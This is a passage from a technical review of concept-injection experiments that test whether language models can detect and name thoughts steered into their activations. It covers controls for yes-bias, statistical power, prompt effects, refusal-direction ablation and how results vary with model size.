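Follow-up controls on Godet's task support this explanation. Qwen2.5-14B chose the steered sentence 89% of the time when asked about an injected thought, and 90% of the time when asked which sentence was the most abstract. The steering vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may well have made a sentence seem more abstract. The model chose the steered sentence only 1% of the time when asked for the most concrete sentence and 5% when asked which it preferred, compared with 20% for guessing. The vector therefore does not simply make the model output the steered sentence's number regardless of the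 question.

Other controls changed the text. When one sentence contained typos and the activations were left alone, both Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma3-27B named that sentence as the one with the injected thought every time. When Qwen saw one steered sentence and another with typos, it chose the typos 94% of the time, and a warning about a possible decoy made almost no difference. These informal checks show that the models did not treat "injected thought" as something different from "odd sentence".

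Zou and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. When they put the concept words themselves in the list of candidates without injecting anything, localization accuracy stayed low. The gate and router heads they found must therefore respond to more than an unusual word. However, their models could answer "none", and an ordinary English word is less conspicuous than a misspelled sentence.

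Rubin and colleagues measured how easy it is to locate an injection from a model's activations. Early in OLMo 3 32B's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a simple classifier could do this 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the classifier reached 99.1%, still more accurate than the model's own answers. In untrained networks, with no question in the prompt, a classifier could sometimes locate a strong injection 256 tokens later. Its accuracy there was 21.5%, compared with 10.9% without an injection.

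Localization therefore asks a model to report something that is easy to read from its activations. Success is weak evidence that the model could report something harder to read, such as the reasoning behind an answer. Rubin and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the same information as the classifier, so their results limit what we can conclude from successful localization but do not explain how models do the task.

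### The entropy objection

*Introspection or entropy* offers a different explanation for apparent detections on yes-or-no questions. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. If an injection acts as noise and makes the model less sure of every answer, the gap between "yes" and "no" shrinks toward zero. For example, if the injection halves every gap, a gap of −8 becomes −4, which looks like a push toward "yes", and a gap of +6 becomes +3, which looks like a push toward "no". If the control questions all have the answer "no", researchers cannot distinguish this shrinkage from a bias toward "yes".

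The post reports tests of 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts. The average net signal, calculated the same way as in Hahami and colleagues, was +0.013. But some models scored far from zero, including Qwen-1.7B (+4.14), Llama-3B (+3.27), OLMo-7B (−2.79) and Qwen-32B (−2.83). A score of 4.14 means the injection raised the odds of "yes" about 60 times more on the detection question than on the factual ones. The near-zero average therefore does not show that none of the models detects injections. The post describes the results as mixed.

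To separate shrinking gaps from a yes-bias, the post reversed the questions, using "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and facts whose correct answer is yes, such as the Earth being round. Injections pushed several models, including Qwen-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-235B, toward "no" on the facts, as the entropy explanation predicts. Gemma-1B moved toward "yes" instead, and Qwen-14B became more likely to call an injected trial a control. The pattern was clearer across questions than across models, and the size of the original gap largely predicted the shift.

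Shrinking gaps cannot explain all of Llama-3.1-8B's results, because Hahami and colleagues' injections slightly widened its gap of −3.96 from layer 8 onward. The injections may have been too weak at those layers to act as noise, since the researchers used vectors of the same few lengths at every layer.

The post also explains why counting answers can hide a shift. If an injection adds 3.2 to a gap of −3.96, the probability of "yes" rises from about 2% to 32%. If it adds the same amount to a gap of −10, the probability rises from 0.005% to about 0.1%, and the model still almost always says "no". A control question about an obvious fact can therefore look unaffected even if the injection shifted its gap just as much.

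In another of the post's tests, the question named a different concept from the one injected, for example "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" when the injected concept was "masquerades". No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the concepts matched. This is evidence that the models were not reading the content of the injection, but it doesn't rule out that they noticed something was wrong.

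The steering vector was still active during the reply, unlike in the tests by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, so it may have supplied the word when the models named the right concept.

### The same controls on much larger models

These problems would be a reason to prefer frontier models if they disappeared as models got larger. Lindsey found that injections at his usual strength did not make Claude Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the bias may not arise in models with enough capacity. But Lindsey counted answers rather than measuring changes in the underlying scores, so his control could have missed the kind of shift just described.

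Lederman and Mahowald ran Lindsey's injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither model claimed a detection on a control trial, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the actual false positive rate could be almost 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

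Both models did well on simple factual controls. Of the questions Qwen answered "no" to before steering, only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" had a "yes" rate above 3% afterwards, at 22.7%.

Controls that resembled the injection prompt more closely gave worse results. In one, Lederman and Mahowald showed steered models a transcript of a researcher talking to another model and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, the steered models said "yes" about the other model as often as they had about themselves.

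The researchers then concentrated on layers and strengths where the models said "yes" more often to questions about themselves. At one of these settings, Qwen still claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and it said "yes" on 16.3% of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates were below the detection rate, so some of the effect remains after the controls at these settings. At other layers, most or all of the effect may come from the wording of the prompt.

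An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper used the difference between first-person and third-person answers as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states. They later wrote first-person prompts as long as the third-person one, and these also produced few detections at early layers, so prompt length had caused much of the difference. With a short third-person prompt, false claims about the other model became much more common, though often still less common than claims about the model itself. Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident that the models have such access.

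A steered model might make false claims about another model even without a yes-bias, because it might detect the disturbance and attribute it to whichever injection the prompt mentions. It would then be detecting a real change without identifying whose state had changed.

Larger models pass the simple test that Llama-3.1-8B failed, but they have a subtler version of the same problem. Concept-injection experiments on a 235-billion-parameter model therefore need to include a closely matched third-person question, just as those on an 8-billion-parameter model need to include a factual one.

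### Detection without content

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detections are content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When Qwen's output reported a detection but named the wrong concept, the wrong guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 wrong guesses). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of about 97% when asked to name a word. "Apple" may therefore be Qwen's default answer when it has detected something and has to name it.

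This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the grader had instructions to accept any related concept as correct. If the researchers injected "lightning" and the model said "weather", the answer counted as correct. The wrong guesses were therefore bound to be unrelated to the injection. Even with this lenient grading, Qwen named a correct concept on at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, far below its best detection rate.

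Three further experiments do not rely on what the wrong guesses were:

- **Priming:** The researchers wrote the concept word into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. For injections at layer 35, this raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points.
- **Stopping early:** When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed. It mentioned the right concept much less often after injections at layers 50 to 90, but about as often after injections at layers 20 to 40.
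- **Timing:** Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

On this account, a model first detects an anomaly and then guesses at its content. The guess is correct if the vector is strong enough to push the injected word into the reply. The account fits *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which also found that detection and identification were mostly separate in Gemma3-27B. It fits the early-layer result less well. If Qwen could still mention the right concept after the injection had stopped, some information about the content must have remained in its earlier activations. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information may influence the output even if the detection mechanism cannot access it.

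A correct name is therefore poor evidence of introspection when choosing a model to study, even if the model is very large. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* relays an argument that detection is the better test, but a bias toward answering yes can produce false detections, so the controls are very important.

### Privileged access and second-order processes

*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that even a detection free of every bias would not be enough. Its first requirement is privileged access, which it defines through mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If t is the text, h(t) the model's hidden activations on that text, and y the correct answer, then privileged access requires that

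I(t; y) is low and I(h(t); y) is high.

In a test of introspection, the text should contain little information about the answer, and the activations should contain a lot. Concept injection meets this condition automatically, because the text is the same with and without an injection.

Some other tests do not meet this standard. In one, researchers label sentences by measuring a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B can do this when the labels follow a familiar distinction, such as whether a sentence describes a moral violation, but they may be judging the sentences rather than reading their own activations. When *Can LLMs Introspect?* used labels based on an activation direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always giving the most common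 label.

On this view, introspection requires privileged access, but privileged access is far from sufficient. A model that classifies a film review as positive also computes its answer from hidden activations, and nobody calls that introspection. An injection seems private only because outside observers cannot see the activations. Reporting it could be ordinary processing for the network.

The argument requires a second-order process, meaning a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. In people, such processes can vary or be impaired independently of the ones they monitor. Two people can be equally accurate at a task but differ in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy, and disrupting certain prefrontal regions can impair confidence judgments without affecting task performance. Comparable evidence in a model would be an intervention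 that disrupted its reports about a computation but left the computation intact.

Besides injections and ordinary control trials, the study used "gaslight prompts", which contain statements like "You are obsessed with X" but leave the model's activations unchanged. When the only options were an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma3-27B often classified these prompts as injections. When gaslighting was offered as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported anything in either version.

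The paper takes this as evidence that models detect irregularities in general. However, a model could recognize a gaslight prompt by reading it, since the text instructs the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama's failure to do so suggests that it had trouble with the three-way task itself, which would make the test less informative about introspection. Llama also did best with injections at layer 2, where an injection most resembles a change to the input. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that some prompts probably produce the same activations as an injection, in which case no model could always tell them apart.

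### Whether detecting an anomaly is enough

Lederman and Mahowald accept that the mechanism may only detect anomalies, but they still call it introspection. They compare it to the human self-knowledge described by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. On Lederman and Mahowald's reading, a person can notice that something in their thinking has changed and then make up a story about what it was. If that counts as introspection in people, it should also count in a model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites the same 1977 work as a warning that apparent self-knowledge can be guesswork.

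The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* grants that anomaly detection could be useful to a language model, for example by directing attention to odd combinations of concepts. But several more steps lie between detecting an anomaly and forming a representation of it that the model can reason about. It is also unclear why such a representation would be about the model itself. Language models learn mostly from text that others wrote, so an odd activation might just as well carry information about the author the model is imitating. The essay compares this to training an animal to call out when it sees red. The call shows that the animal responds to red things, but it is hard to prove that the animal also represents its own experience of red.

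A correct localization meets this reference's working definition of introspection, even if the model found the right sentence because it seemed odd. The definition does not include the second-order process that *Can LLMs Introspect?* requires, and none of the experiments on small or large models has demonstrated such a process. Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is close to that stricter standard.

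The stricter standard also weakens the case for choosing a model because its reports are impressive. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that no behavioural test can establish a second-order process, because such a claim is about how the network produces its answer. Outside researchers looking for such a process therefore need a model whose components they can alter.

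## Telling an absent capacity from one the test failed to bring out

A small model that fails an introspection test may lack the capacity, or the test may not have brought it out. In Ferrara's study of small open models, Qwen3-14B gave a usable answer on only 5 of 384 trials because it writes out its reasoning first and the test cut replies off at 128 tokens. Ferrara excluded it from the results. The smallest model he kept, with 0.5 billion parameters, failed to answer in the required format on 83% to 88% of trials. Neither failure shows whether the model could detect a change in its activations. Other cases are harder to recognize because the model clearly answers "no".

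### A signal behind the answer "no"

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found such a case in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a mid-sized model. A transformer stores the keys and values at each position in the text it reads so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token. The researchers injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation. They then switched the injection off, kept the altered keys and values, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. They had written the opening exchange themselves, so the model could not infer the injection from odd replies of its own.

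They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes" instead of collecting replies. With the standard prompt, the injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

A long document might change the answers regardless of its content, so the researchers also tried other texts of similar length, including nonsense filler, a piece about gardening and a history of introspection in psychology. They scored each prompt by its balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one. The explanatory document reached 70%, and none of the others exceeded 57% with the same question.

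The control for yes-bias gave mixed results. On plain factual questions, injections moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they moved it by up to 25.8 points. Injections may therefore generally affect answers the model is unsure of. That explains the main result less well, because the model was fairly sure of its "no" when there was no injection.

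### How many trials a null result needs

A researcher who only collected replies would almost certainly have missed the shift from 0.2% to 0.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, with a two-sided 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of trials needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 0.2% and 0.3%, this comes to about 39,000 trials with an injection and as many without. For 0.8% and 39.9%, about 13 of each would be enough.

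Experiments in this field often use few trials. If a model's true detection rate is 0.3%, 50 injection trials will produce no detections 86% of the time. Zero detections in 50 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials with no detections.

Reading the probabilities avoids the problem, because one run of the network gives the exact probability of "yes" for a given prompt and vector. Results can still vary between concepts and prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged over nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector, so the result could be different for other concepts.

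Some studies make the model always output its most likely word, which hides even more than sampling does. If the probability of "yes" rises from 1% to 40% but "no" is still more likely, the model answers "no" every time.

### Where the signal fades

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to see how the answer develops inside the network. The injection ended at layer 42 of 64, but a preference for "yes" appeared only around layer 48. By layers 58 to 62, the lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% after an injection. That probability dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

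The researchers suggest that post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, that such claims may be rare in the pre-training text, or that the model may default to "no" on an unfamiliar question. They did not test these explanations. The logit lens is also only a rough guide, so its near-100% reading is not an answer the model was about to give.

In a second test, the researchers asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. The model answered by choosing a number from a list that they reshuffled between trials. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice, which would be log₂(9), or 3.17 bits, if the choice always revealed the concept. The highest value was 1.66 bits, equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts to about three (9 / 2^1.66 ≈ 2.8).

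This figure came from layer 62 and a different prompt, which asked in poetic language whether anything was "echoing" and included the history of introspection. With the prompt that gave 39.9% detection, the value was 1.05 bits, up from 0.61 without the explanatory document. The average also combines very different results for different concepts. In the best case, the readout identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread". It identified "death" on 89% of trials with the poetic prompt and 6% with the other.

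The information about the concept was therefore present, but this does not show that the model recognized an injection. A trace of "programming" could make the model more likely to pick that item from the list even if it detected nothing unusual. The mutual information was highest with prompts where detection was no better than chance.

### What other prompts bring out

The main comparison used 24 prompts, which combined four descriptions of the intervention with six document options, one of which was no document. With an accurate description and no document, balanced accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best prompt, which asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and included the nonsense filler, reached 84%.

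A researcher who tried only the accurate description would have concluded that the model had no such ability. But the prompt with the highest score is not necessarily the best test of introspection. If an injection makes the model more likely to think of music, it can truthfully say that music seems salient without detecting the interference. The model answers the question about an injected thought correctly less often, but a correct answer requires it to detect the interference.

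The model also did about as well with a prompt containing the false statement that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, so it apparently could not tell what kind of change they had made. No prompt is likely to work for every model, since the explanatory document made a larger Llama model worse at the task.

### Removing the habit of refusal

Post-training teaches assistants to refuse harmful requests and often to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested whether this habit suppresses detections in Gemma3-27B. The researchers took the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, called the refusal direction r, and removed it from the residual stream:

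h′ = h − w · [(h · r) / ‖r‖²] · r

The weight w sets how much of the component to remove. In a stream of two numbers, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), removing all of it leaves (0, 4).

This change raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The comparison used an injection strength of 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. The original model detected 38% of injections at strength 4, so the improvement over its best setting is about 26 percentage points rather than 53. The share of injections that the model both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, close to the original model's rate at strength 4.

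Both rates rose, so the model may only have become readier to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates this readiness from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. For the altered model, d′ is 0.35 − (−1.45) = 1.8. For the original model, d′ depends on a false positive rate too low to measure. If the true rate was 0.12%, or about 1 in 900, d′ was also 1.8. At that rate, a few hundred control trials could easily have produced no false positives. The original model may therefore have been just as sensitive but needed more evidence to say "yes".

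That would be elicitation in the strict sense. The explanatory document for Qwen seems to have done more than that. If the average probabilities are treated as rates, d′ rose from 0.13 to 2.15, far more than a lower threshold could explain.

A lower threshold would also make a bias toward answering yes more visible. Repeating the injections with factual questions on the altered model would show how much of the increase comes from this bias.

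The effect also appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment on Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, using the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No". Each model's largest gain in detections over false positives ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma, with the three small models in between. Removing a random direction usually gave no gain. These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, with only ten control trials per setting, so they probably overstate what the small models can do. They still make it risky to treat a small model's default "no" as evidence of incapacity.

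In a related experiment, the researchers trained the same five models on about 1,000 pairs of replies. The preferred reply said the model had some functional counterpart of human internal states, and the other denied it. This training improved detection of injections at strength 2 in all five models and kept false positives near zero. Training the models to sound emotional caused many false positives, and training them to sound tentative had no effect. The pairs contained no injections, so they could not have directly taught the models to detect them.

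### A trained bias vector

The researchers also trained a single vector for Gemma3-27B and added it to the output of one MLP layer on every run, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. At the best layer, detection rose by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming rose by 54.7 points, with no false positives. Detection can't exceed 100%, so the starting rate must have been about 25% or less, below the 38% in the main experiment.

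The added vector is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about whether there was an injection. The rest of the network has to detect the injection. Success with a bias vector is therefore better evidence of an existing capacity than success with an adapter, which can learn a new response to each input.

However, adding a constant vector to a network's activations can bring into use parts of the network that previously had no effect on the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concludes that the vector mainly amplifies existing components, but in its own analysis the most important gate contributed much less with the vector in place, while features in late layers contributed more. The vector also generally pushed the model toward "yes", although this caused no false positives on the control trials.

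The improvement did not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. When the researchers prefilled an earlier reply, the original model recognized this 36.3% of the time, while the model with the bias vector did so 16.1% of the time. The vector also made the model less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers to test questions. It seems to have made the model more assertive, which improved its performance with injected thoughts but worsened it on these other tasks.

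### A signal in stated confidence

Ferrara's null result is based on far more data than a typical failed test. His largest set of runs contains 11,216 pairs of intervention and sham trials with usable answers. He applied an equivalence test, which shows how large an effect the data can rule out, and it put the models' advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

That limit covers only sampling error. Interventions made some answers unusable, and Ferrara normally dropped those pairs. When he counted unusable answers as no evidence of a change, d′ went from +0.004 to −0.122. This shift is much larger than the sampling error, so the result is less precise than the limit suggests. Still, neither scoring method shows successful detection.

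A large sample also does not help if the answer never changes. About two-thirds of the pairs came from Qwen2.5-7B. In a smaller set of runs, that model reported no change on all 190 trials with a usable answer. Mistral-7B, which supplied the other pairs, reported a change on 95% of intervention trials and 90% of sham trials. Both models always output their most likely word, so the test could not detect a shift too small to reverse the answer.

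Qwen's stated confidence did change, averaging 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham. In a randomly chosen pair of one intervention trial and one sham trial, confidence would be lower on the intervention trial 64.7% of the time, counting ties as half. This was the largest of eight such results, and Ferrara did not correct for choosing it, but its 95% interval (57% to 72%) is well above the 50% expected by chance.

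Ferrara first treated this as evidence that Qwen could tell when its own answers were right. *OWMI* (Ferrara, 2026), the documentation for his software, corrects that reading. Qwen always answered "no change", so it was right on every sham trial and wrong on every intervention trial. Its confidence tracked the intervention, so it also predicted whether the answer was right. The intervention might also have made Qwen less confident about everything. Asking for its confidence in an unrelated fact during the same intervention would test this.

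The type of intervention mattered too. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 7% of trials with the intended intervention and 5% of sham trials, but on 38% of trials with a random direction. Ferrara interprets this as a response to general disturbance, and a yes-bias could also explain it. Either way, the model's answers were sensitive to some changes in its activations at that layer, though not to the intended one.

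### An order of tests

Before concluding that a small model lacks the capacity, a researcher can work through four questions:

| Question | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can a simple classifier detect the injection from activations where the model answers? | The model may have had nothing to report. Change the injection or try a better classifier. | The information is there, but the model may not use it. |
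| Does the injection move the "yes" and "no" scores more than it does on control questions? | The report does not depend on the injection with this prompt. | The injection affects the report, even if the written answer stays the same. |
| Do other prompts produce more detections without many more false positives? | The prompts tried do not bring out the capacity. | The first prompt was at fault, and the model has at least a limited capacity. |
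| Does light training help on concepts outside the training set? | The model probably has no readily available capacity for this kind of report. | Training either brought out the capacity or created it. |

The classifier comes first because a model's failure is evidence of an absent capacity only if there was something to detect. Ferrara ran it at the injection and at later layers. At layers 20 and 24, the classifier made no errors on 48 held-out examples in either of the two models he checked, so the trace had not faded on its way to the answer.

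Such a result does not show that the model has access to the information, since Rubin and colleagues could partly locate injections even in untrained networks. Their main classifiers also had an advantage over the model, because each learned from 288 labelled trials while the model received no examples. In a separate test with untrained networks, classifiers that located injections in numbered sentences fell to chance when the researchers removed the numbers. A classifier can evidently depend on details of the format that a model has no reason to use. A researcher could test whether the model uses the same information by removing the direction that the classifier uses and checking whether the model's scores change.

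Failure at one layer is also weak evidence about other layers. OLMo 3 32B located injections at layer 6 much less often than injections at the first layer, although the classifier that Rubin and colleagues trained was still right 83.1% of the time at layer 6. A study that used only layer 6 would have seriously underestimated the model's ability to locate injections.

### Control models

A positive control is a model that should pass the test, so if it fails too, the test is at fault. Ferrara used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that he had trained for the task, and it made no errors. This rules out a broken test, but the test may still be too insensitive to reveal a weak ability. The control was also imperfect because it had learned to report activations replaced by a random direction, while the runs at graded strengths multiplied the existing activations by a constant. Gemma3-27B would be a useful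 second control, since it detects a moderate share of injections without special training.

The base version of Gemma3-27B can serve as a negative control, a model that should fail the test. It claimed a detection on about 40% of injection trials, slightly more than the post-trained version, but also on 42.3% of control trials, so its claims did not distinguish injection trials from control trials. If a new prompt made this model appear to succeed, the scoring would probably be at fault.

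Controls matter most for light training, since longer training can create the ability to detect injections in a model that previously detected almost none. In one experiment from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, OLMo-3.1-32B claimed detections 11.5 points less often on injection trials than on control trials after supervised fine-tuning. After the researchers trained it further on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs, it claimed detections 14.4 points more often on injection trials. As a control, they repeated the preference training with the better and worse replies randomly swapped, and the difference was only 0.6 points.

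The extra text alone therefore did not produce the improvement, and the model had to learn which replies people preferred. This leaves open whether preference training revealed an ability or created one. The gate is weaker in Gemma's base model, which suggests that preference training created at least part of the mechanism.

A stricter control would apply the same light training to a base model and to a network with random weights. If they learned the task as quickly as the post-trained model, the ability probably came from the training data. If only the post-trained model improved after a few examples, and the same internal components produced its answers before and after training, it more likely had the capacity already. Testing on vectors made by a different method would also help.

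Even if every test came out negative, a researcher could not conclude that the model has no introspective capacity. The results would support a narrower claim, for example that a 4-billion-parameter model detected at most 1% of injections with each of 20 prompts, at the layers and strengths tested.

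## Whether detecting injected concepts requires a minimum size

A small model that fails a test differs from a frontier model in its training as well as its size, so one failure is weak evidence about how large a model has to be. Comparing several sizes on the same task gives better evidence. In the same paper as their fine-tuning experiments, Hahami and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. They used 1,000 concept vectors, half for concrete nouns and half for abstract contrasts such as determinism and indeterminism, and injected them at every third layer and at six strengths.

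One task was to say which of five sentences contained the injection, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. At its best setting, Llama-1B did no better than guessing, while Llama-3B reached about 65% and Llama-8B about 88%. The Gemma results were clearest when the models had to pick the stronger of two injections of abstract concepts. The 2-, 4- and 26-billion-parameter models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, where guessing would score 50%. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the ability appears at 2 to 3 billion parameters and generally grows with size, though not at every step.

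The evidence for a lower limit comes from Llama-1B alone, because the smallest Gemma model has 2 billion parameters. Llama-1B also learned to localize injections after light fine-tuning, so its size does not rule out the ability. The Llama models also differ in more than size, since the 8-billion-parameter model comes from an earlier release (3.1) than the other two (3.2).

Differences between model families can be as large as differences between sizes. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored about as well on comparing strengths as Llama-3.1-8B did in Hahami and colleagues' earlier study, where Llama's best score was 83%, although the two studies used different vectors. On Zou and colleagues' ten-token task, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged lower than the 4-billion-parameter one.

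### How scoring can create a threshold

Hahami and colleagues count the sentence number with the highest score as the model's answer. This can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a small model by default scores "1" three points above every other number, and an injection raises the score of the altered sentence's number by two points. The model still answers "1" every time, so it is right only on the 20% of trials where sentence 1 was altered. If a larger model has the same bias but the injection adds four points, it is right every time. Accuracy rises from 20% to 100%, although the effect of the injection only doubles.

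Hahami and colleagues moved the injection through all the positions, which stops this habit from raising the average score, but the habit can still hide a weak signal. Researchers could look for a weak signal in Llama-1B by measuring how much the score for each sentence's number rises when that sentence contains the injection. If the score doesn't rise in Llama-1B but rises a lot in Llama-3B, there may be a threshold between the two sizes. A small rise in Llama-1B would point to the ability growing gradually with size.

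### Peak scores and average scores

The results also look different depending on whether they come from the best combination of layer and strength or from an average over all of them:

| Model | Peak, five sentences (chance 20%) | Peak, ten sentences (chance 10%) | Average, ten sentences (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 20% or less | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3B | about 65% | 100% | 14.4% |
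| Llama-8B | about 88% | 100% | 16.8% |

Llama-8B can be perfect at its best setting and barely above chance on average because localization works only in a few early layers. The ten-sentence test covered 11 of its 32 layers at four strengths, or 44 settings. If the model were either perfect or guessing at each setting, the share of perfect settings would be

(average − chance) / (100% − chance) = (16.8 − 10) / 90 ≈ 7.6%

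That is about 3 of the 44 settings. The peak better measures whether a model can do the task at all, because the average depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. If success is confined to the first few layers, adding more layers lowers the average.

The strengths are not comparable between models either, because Hahami and colleagues added vectors of the same few lengths to every model. Rubin and colleagues found that activations in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B have a typical length of about 2.5, so a vector of length 5 is about twice as long as a typical activation there. The concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* have an average length of 4,664 in Gemma3-27B. They come from a much later layer, but a vector of length 5 would be about a thousandth as long and might have no visible effect there. A model's average result over fixed strengths may therefore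 reflect the scale of its activations as much as its abilities.

Peak scores avoid some of these problems, but they are inconsistent between the two tests. Llama-3B reached 65% with five sentences and 100% with ten, although ten should be harder. The five-sentence test used all 1,000 vectors and the ten-sentence test only 50 concepts, which may explain part of the difference, but the paper does not discuss the discrepancy. Llama-1B peaked well below Llama-3B and Llama-8B in both tests. Llama-8B peaked higher than Llama-3B only in the five-sentence test.

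### Models that use only some of their parameters

The largest Gemma model in the comparison is hard to rank by size because it is a mixture of experts, a network whose layers contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. The model stores 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion at a time. Hahami and colleagues treat it as the largest Gemma because the full set of parameters gives it more capacity to represent things. Measured by parameters in use, it is about the same size as the 4-billion-parameter model, and the difference between its 95% and the smaller model's 90% would not be an effect of size.

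In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count matters more if detection requires a large store of features to recognize that an activation doesn't fit its context, while the active count matters more if detection requires more computation on each token. An injection could also change which experts the model selects, leaving a trace that has no equivalent in an ordinary network. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest testing whether the detection signal in mixture-of-experts models is concentrated in a few experts.

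The same ambiguity affects the large open models. The Qwen3-235B that Lederman and Mahowald tested uses only 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than Gemma3-27B and about one-eighteenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Yet it detected injections more often than the Llama model, which is larger in both total parameters and parameters used per token.

### Comparisons between larger models

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared Qwen3-235B with Gemma3-27B on seven versions of the injection question. With three of them, neither model falsely claimed an injection, and Qwen detected more injections than Gemma. These were the standard prompt, a version that offered the chance to talk about any concept instead, and a version that understated how often injections occurred and asked for caution. Requiring an answer in the form "Detection: Yes/No" largely eliminated Gemma's detections but not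 Qwen's.

Both models made more false claims and detected fewer injections when given two looser prompts. One prompt asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, and the other described injections as strong associations "on the tip of your tongue".

The study takes Qwen's success with the rigid format as a sign that introspection is more robust in larger models, but Qwen may just be better at handling awkward instructions in general. The two models also come from different developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

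Pearson-Vogel and colleagues first found that the latent signal in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen became much stronger when the prompt included a document explaining how detection might work. They then repeated the experiment on two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The table gives balanced accuracy when the prompt accurately described the injection. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the most information they recovered about the injected concept with any prompt, out of a possible 3.17 bits.

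| Model | No document | Explanatory document | Information about the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% | 1.66 bits |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% | 1.19 bits |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.92 bits |

The larger Qwen model did better with the explanatory document, but it also scored 79% to 94% with every other document, including the gardening text and the nonsense filler. It apparently needed some text before the question, but that text did not have to be an explanation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that this model rarely reported injections, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that it was also weak in their experiment without a document.

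Llama-3.3-70B did best of the three without a document and worst with the explanatory one. A score below 50% means that it answered "yes" more often when there was no injection. Its false positive rate with the document was 97%, so the detection rate must have been about 73%:

(73% + 3%) / 2 ≈ 38%

The explanatory document seems to have made the model more likely to answer "yes", and the injection then made that answer less likely. A researcher who tested the models only with the document would rank Llama-3.3-70B below the 32-billion-parameter model. Testing without the document would reverse the ranking.

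Even comparing the two Qwen models does not isolate the effect of size, because the smaller one is specialized for programming and the larger one is a general assistant. Injection strength also differed: 20 for the smaller Qwen, 10 for the larger one and 2.5 for Llama. The larger models' results come from three versions of each concept vector, compared with ten for the smaller Qwen. Identification did not improve with size, since both larger models yielded less information about which concept the researchers had injected.

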